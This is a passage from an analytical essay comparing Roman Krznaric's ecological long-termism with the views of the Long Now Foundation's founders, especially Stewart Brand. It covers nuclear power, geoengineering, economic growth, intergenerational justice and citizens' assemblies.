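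Ialenti's trip comes closer to outside observation, though everyone he met worked for the Foundation, donated to it or took an active part in it. Around the campfire they barely mentioned the Clock. They talked about Easter Island, science fiction and reviving the woolly mammoth, and told him that the Foundation was "about much more than the clock". He was never bored, and he knew of no better setting for thinking about climate change and nuclear risk. If the trip lengthened anyone's thinking, the company and conversation probably contributed more than the Clock did.

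None of these people cites a study that measures whether a monument or artwork of this kind changes behaviour. The closest evidence comes from Future Design, the Japanese planning exercise that Krznaric admires, but its participants played a role and made a decision, which visitors to the Clock will not do. Once the Clock opens, researchers could compare visitors' choices before and after the climb.

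## Where Krznaric's aims differ from the founders'

Krznaric speaks warmly of the Foundation's work and seldom criticises its founders. The one contrast he draws himself is between people who expect technology to secure the long-term future and people who come to the subject through ecology. The other differences emerge from comparing his work with theirs, mostly with Brand's, since Brand has written at length about energy and the environment.

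### What long-term thinking is for

Besides Hitler's Thousand Year Reich, Krznaric gives other examples of long-term thinking with a bad purpose. His essay for the Long Now Foundation quotes Gus Levy, a former head of Goldman Sachs, boasting that the bank was "long-term greedy, not short-term greedy". Krznaric is also wary of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician whom people interested in the long term like to quote on the wisdom of the past. He told the FUTURES Podcast that Burke opposed the French Revolution because he wanted the king and the aristocrats to keep their power.

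Krznaric instead proposes one-planet thriving as the overriding aim, or telos in ancient Greek. He explains it with two rules from the ecological economist Herman Daly. People should use resources no faster than the Earth can regenerate them, for instance by felling timber only as fast as it grows back. They should also create no more waste than the Earth can absorb, which limits how much fossil fuel they can burn. In 2020 he cited a Global Footprint Network estimate that humanity was using the equivalent of 1.6 Earths a year, though he admits that the figure depends on the method.

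Both rules are about looking after a place. Krznaric took this emphasis from Janine Benyus, a pioneer of modelling technology on nature. She points out that species last for ten thousand generations by taking care of the place that will take care of their offspring. So Krznaric gives equal weight to Eno's Big Here and Long Now.

The Foundation describes its purpose in more open-ended terms. Rose, who ran it for years but was not a founder, told Heaney in *Interview with Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation* that much of long-term thinking is about "preserving options for future generations". If one generation cuts down all the old redwoods of the Pacific Northwest, the next cannot choose whether to keep them. Rose also wanted to keep long-term thinking from becoming an ideology that anyone might find threatening. He had in mind the giant Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan, which the Taliban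 blew up because of the religion the statues represented.

Keeping options open would prevent much of the damage that worries Krznaric, since an extinct species is an option lost for good. But it gives less guidance when options conflict. A dam, for example, gives later generations cheap power but floods a valley they might have wanted. Krznaric's goal at least gives people a clear priority, the living world, although it means deciding on behalf of future people what matters most. His best defence is that future people will need a habitable planet whatever else they want.

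Brand has come close to the same goal. In *Elements of a Durable Civilization*, Brand (2024) proposed that people secure their own continuity by "blending in with Earth's continuity". He wants them to look after rivers, ecosystems and the climate as carefully as they look after bridges.

Krznaric and Brand disagree more about how much danger civilisation is in. Krznaric cites Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studied 90 ancient civilisations and found that they lasted 336 years on average. He concludes that today's will also die unless it changes fundamentally. Brand agrees that regional civilisations die all the time, but says that civilisation as a practice has continued without a gap since the first cities. He thinks the present one is robust because it is so complex. But the practice survived earlier collapses because people elsewhere carried it on, which could not happen if a global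 civilisation collapsed, so the historical record supports Brand's optimism less than he thinks.

### Escape, split and fix

Krznaric told the FUTURES Podcast that he had tried hard to see technology as a neutral tool but had become sceptical of certain kinds. "Techno-escape" is his name for the hope that humanity will survive by settling other worlds. He finds the idea romantic, but says that making Mars habitable could take centuries, if it is possible at all, and that people who expect to leave the Earth may take less care of it. He argues that a sensible mountaineer makes sure the base camp is in order before trying a dangerous summit. Once people have learned to live within the Earth's limits, he says, they can alter Mars as much as they like.

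Krznaric uses "techno-split" to mean the division of humanity into enhanced and ordinary people, through longer lives, brain implants or minds copied onto computers. Like the historian Yuval Noah Harari, he fears that the rich would enhance themselves first and treat everyone else as colonial rulers treated their subjects. But he also half expects that the cyborgs of the next two centuries will fall in love and get anxious much as people do now, and the moral connection would then hold.

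"Techno-fix" is the belief that society can carry on as it is because technology will repair the damage. Krznaric's main example is geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate. It can't be tested on another planet first, and a mistake could stop the Asian monsoon and kill billions of people. He does not think the living have a right to impose such risks on later generations, and prefers "an economic revolution rather than a technological revolution".

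In the same interview, Krznaric described people interested in transhumanism (the use of technology to surpass human limits), Mars and technological solutions. He said he knew a lot of them, for example through his involvement in the Long Now Foundation, and contrasted them with the time rebels of the ecological movement. He did not name any of the Foundation's founders, and he put the Clock in a separate group, with the arts.

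Of the founders, Brand comes closest to what Krznaric calls techno-fix. In *We Are as Gods and Have to Get Good at It*, Brand (2009) said he had reversed his view of nuclear power. He had opposed it because of the waste, without considering that the alternative in practice was burning vast amounts of coal. A visit to Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, had started to change his mind.

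Stewart Brand made the full case for nuclear power in his book *Whole Earth Discipline*. In the nuclear chapter, online as the Long Now Foundation's *New Nukes*, he compares the waste from generating one person's lifetime electricity. Nuclear power would leave enough to fill a Coke can, while coal would leave 68 tons of solid waste and 77 tons of carbon dioxide. He also argues that cities need constant power, and that wind and solar take up too much land. By the figures he quotes, a 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant covers a third of a square mile, while a wind farm with the same output would need more than 200 square miles and a solar array more than 50.

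Other environmentalists disputed this at once. Amory Lovins, an energy expert whose work on efficiency Brand admires, answered the chapter in RMI's *Four Nuclear Myths* (2009). The myths he listed include Brand's claims about reliability and land, and the idea that fighting climate change requires every option, including nuclear power. Support for nuclear power therefore does not neatly separate technologists from ecologists. Brand ranks saving energy above every other measure, including new reactors.

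Brand and Krznaric differ more clearly on nuclear waste. Brand helped found an organisation devoted to the next 10,000 years, but he called it "bonkers" to demand that waste stay sealed for that long, as if people then would be just like us. He prefers Canada's plan, which keeps used fuel accessible so that later generations can decide what to do with it. This follows Rose's principle of preserving options. Krznaric lists nuclear waste among the things people dump on the future "as if there was nobody there". Canada's plan meets only part of his objection, because later Canadians will still inherit the waste even if they can choose how to store it.

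Brand is even more enthusiastic about genetic engineering. In *Rethinking Green*, a talk for the Foundation, Brand (2009) argued that engineered crops let farmers plough less, use less pesticide and leave more land wild. According to Dialogue Earth's *Update from a green guru*, a review of his book, he thinks environmentalists have done more harm by opposing the technology than by anything else. He later co-founded Revive & Restore, which uses biotechnology to help conserve wildlife.

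Brand has a partial answer to Krznaric on geoengineering. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Brand suggested testing the same method over the far north alone, where only a few nations would have to agree. This would be safer than a global trial, but it would not satisfy Krznaric if cooling the Arctic altered rainfall elsewhere, because the people affected would have had no say.

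Brand does not share the dream of escaping Earth. In *Stewart Brand on Starting Things and Staying Curious* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), he said he no longer thought humans would reach the stars, and cited Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a voyage lasting generations goes wrong. Krznaric had the same novel beside him during his FUTURES Podcast interview and drew much the same lesson from it.

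Krznaric said little about artificial intelligence in 2020, before the release of ChatGPT. His essay mentions it once, as the controller of lethal autonomous weapons. He told Darmody that AI, engineered pandemics and, to some extent, automation carried potential long-term risks. On the FUTURES Podcast he mentioned superintelligence only as one interest of people who want to enhance humans.

In *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?*, Brand (2000) observed that computers and biotechnology were hard to keep up with and sped up their own development, whereas the telephone and the car eventually stopped changing so quickly. By 2024 he was more concerned about alarmism. He listed AI with climate change, nuclear war and the Y2K computer bug as things that people call existential threats. He considers most of them serious, but thinks that declaring any of them certain to end civilisation poisons public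 debate. Krznaric has also said he does not believe that climate change makes collapse inevitable, but he asks for precaution even when a disaster is only possible.

### Growth and its limits

Krznaric compares people who believe in endless economic growth to a child who keeps blowing up a balloon without expecting it to burst. He rejects "green growth", which he thinks would only postpone a breakdown. He wants a post-growth economy that does not depend on rising GDP, and his usual model is Raworth's doughnut. He told the FUTURES Podcast that he doesn't even use the language of reforming capitalism, and that he has a bit of his grandfather's Marxism in him.

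Brand endorsed nearly the opposite view when he co-wrote the Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*, a 2015 statement that treats modern technology as the way to protect nature. Asafu-Adjaye, Blomqvist and colleagues list him as the Foundation's cofounder and president on the movement's website, *Ecomodernism*. The manifesto accepts that humanity must shrink its impact on the environment, but denies that societies must live in harmony with nature to avoid collapse. It calls fixed limits to consumption "so theoretical as to be functionally irrelevant".

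The manifesto's alternative is "decoupling", which is relative when environmental damage grows more slowly than the economy and absolute when total damage peaks and then falls while the economy keeps growing. Brand and his co-writers think intensive farming, dense cities and nuclear power can achieve this, because people who depend less on wild land will leave more of it alone. They point out that the land needed to grow one person's food fell by half in the fifty years from the mid-1960s.

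Much depends on whether absolute decoupling can happen quickly enough, and the manifesto's own evidence is mixed. The area of production forest had fallen in absolute terms, by 50 million hectares in twenty years. Developed countries were using less nitrogen per unit of production, but total nitrogen pollution kept rising. Countries were also cutting the carbon intensity of their economies too slowly to keep warming reliably below two degrees. This evidence weakens Krznaric's balloon analogy, because some kinds of damage can fall while the economy grows. But it leaves open whether decoupling will keep the climate safe, and his case for limits is strongest on climate.

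Krznaric and Brand also both use Salk's S-shaped curve. Krznaric takes it to mean that nothing grows forever, including economies. Brand applies it to population, which he expects to start shrinking soon. He thinks long-term thinking will then become necessary, but he does not conclude that economies must stop growing.

### What the living owe

Krznaric accuses people today of colonising the future. He grew up in Australia, which Britain had claimed under the doctrine of terra nullius, or nobody's land, as if no Indigenous people lived there. He said in Flourish's *Long Time with Roman Krznaric* that people now treat the future as "tempus nullius", nobody's time, and dump environmental damage and technological risk on it.

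Krznaric ties this injustice to the racism inherited from slavery and colonial rule, because environmental damage tends to fall hardest on people who already suffer from that racism. He told Flourish that when Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, Goldman Sachs had its own generators and sandbags, while over half a million people, disproportionately people of colour, went without services such as water and health care. He counts Black Lives Matter among the time rebels, and joined a protest in Oxford to bring down a statue of the colonialist Cecil Rhodes.

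Brand's concern for justice in his environmental writing is mostly about poverty today. In his 2009 talk he stressed that five out of six people live in the developing world, where people are moving to cities and gradually getting reliable electricity and better food. The manifesto says that a new coal plant in Bangladesh would pollute but also save lives, although six years earlier Brand had wanted the big economies to make coal illegal. Brand is concerned with how poor people can get what rich people have, while Krznaric also considers how the rich got it and what they owe as a result.

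Krznaric supports his case for future people with figures from the writer Richard Fisher. About 100 billion people have lived and died in the past 50,000 years, and 7.7 billion were alive when he wrote. If births continue at this century's rate, another 6.75 trillion people will be born in the next 50,000 years, more than sixty times the number of dead and living combined.

The figure assumes about 135 million births every year for 50,000 years, but Brand expects the population to fall. Even at half that rate, future people would outnumber everyone who has lived so far by about thirty to one. The count is more useful for showing that future people matter than for deciding how much the living should give up for them. Krznaric doesn't need such a distant horizon. His minimum for long-term thinking is a hundred years, and more than 13 billion people would be born in that time at 135 million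 births a year.

Brand's 2024 essay does not argue from the number of future people. He appeals to the continuity of civilisation and of life on Earth, which could matter just as much with a small population. Rose counts 400 generations in each direction from the present. This gives people a place in a long story without implying that a future with more people has a stronger claim.

### Assemblies, courts and culture

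Krznaric wants political institutions that give future people a voice. He wants to replace Britain's House of Lords with a citizens' assembly called the House of the Future, whose members would not face elections or be beholden to corporations. His best-known example is Ireland, where an assembly helped bring about the referendum that changed the constitution on abortion. He told Darmody that campaigners had already worked on the issue for decades. The Irish case shows that an assembly can help with a question politicians find difficult, but it gives little evidence of how well one would plan for the year 2100.

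Krznaric also wants legal rights for people who are not yet born, which he finds no stranger than the rights corporations gained in the nineteenth century. In the Philippines, a lawyer named Oposa sued the government on behalf of 43 children over licences to cut down old forests, and won in 1993. Krznaric also supports making ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature, an international crime.

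Krznaric relies on Future Design for evidence that ordinary people can plan for the long term. Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped to found Future Design and studies it at Kochi University of Technology. When a would-be candidate for mayor of London told Krznaric that people would not pay higher taxes for the climate, he answered with its water-rates study. He gave Darmody no numbers of participants or sums of money, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was. The role may not change anyone's mind permanently, but that may not matter for an assembly, because a binding decision that members make while in the role can outlast their change of mind.

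Krznaric also answers people who think democracy is too slow. The scientist James Lovelock, whose judgement on climate Brand trusts, once suggested suspending it temporarily to deal with the ecological crisis. Krznaric replies with the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which he introduced in *The Good Ancestor* to compare how well countries provide for later generations. He told the FUTURES Podcast that authoritarian governments generally do badly on carbon emissions, deforestation, long-term investment in health and education, and wealth inequality. Russia, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia fit this pattern, while China and Singapore are exceptions.

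An index of this kind can show that democracies do better on average, but not that democracy is the reason, since many of them are also rich. The result also depends on what the index counts. Someone who cared only about infrastructure might rank China much higher. Because the index compares national governments, it cannot show that citizens' assemblies would do better than parliaments. Krznaric himself says existing democracies could do far better.

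The Foundation works mainly through culture, with talks, essays and the Clock. Brand gives its mission as "fostering long-term responsibility" in the first chapter of his book, which is online as the Long Now Foundation's *Scale, Scope, Stakes, Speed*. But its founders do not avoid politics. In 2009 Brand called for the main governments to work together on climate, and said China might lead because its leaders were mostly trained as engineers. He told Conversations with Tyler that a job with the governor of California had cured him of his "lazy libertarianism". There he met water department officials who had recorded a river's flow for decades, whoever was in power. Brand tends to trust competent professionals to look after the long term, while Krznaric would rather trust a random sample of the public.

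Krznaric does not think institutions change by themselves. He told the FUTURES Podcast that a society changes when its stories change, and that people can then build new institutions on those stories. Hillis's reason for building the Clock is similar. Krznaric also told Flourish that he values Eno, along with Paterson and Robinson, for bringing a longer view into the culture that shapes politics and economics.

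Eno may be closer to Krznaric politically than Brand is. Flourish's notes to the interview describe Eno as an activist for human rights and progressive change, and Eno's original argument for the long now compared care for descendants with the end of slavery. These similarities don't prove that he shares Krznaric's economics. The Foundation does not require its contributors to agree, and its *Essays* page lists Krznaric's case against endless growth together with essays by Brand and Hillis.
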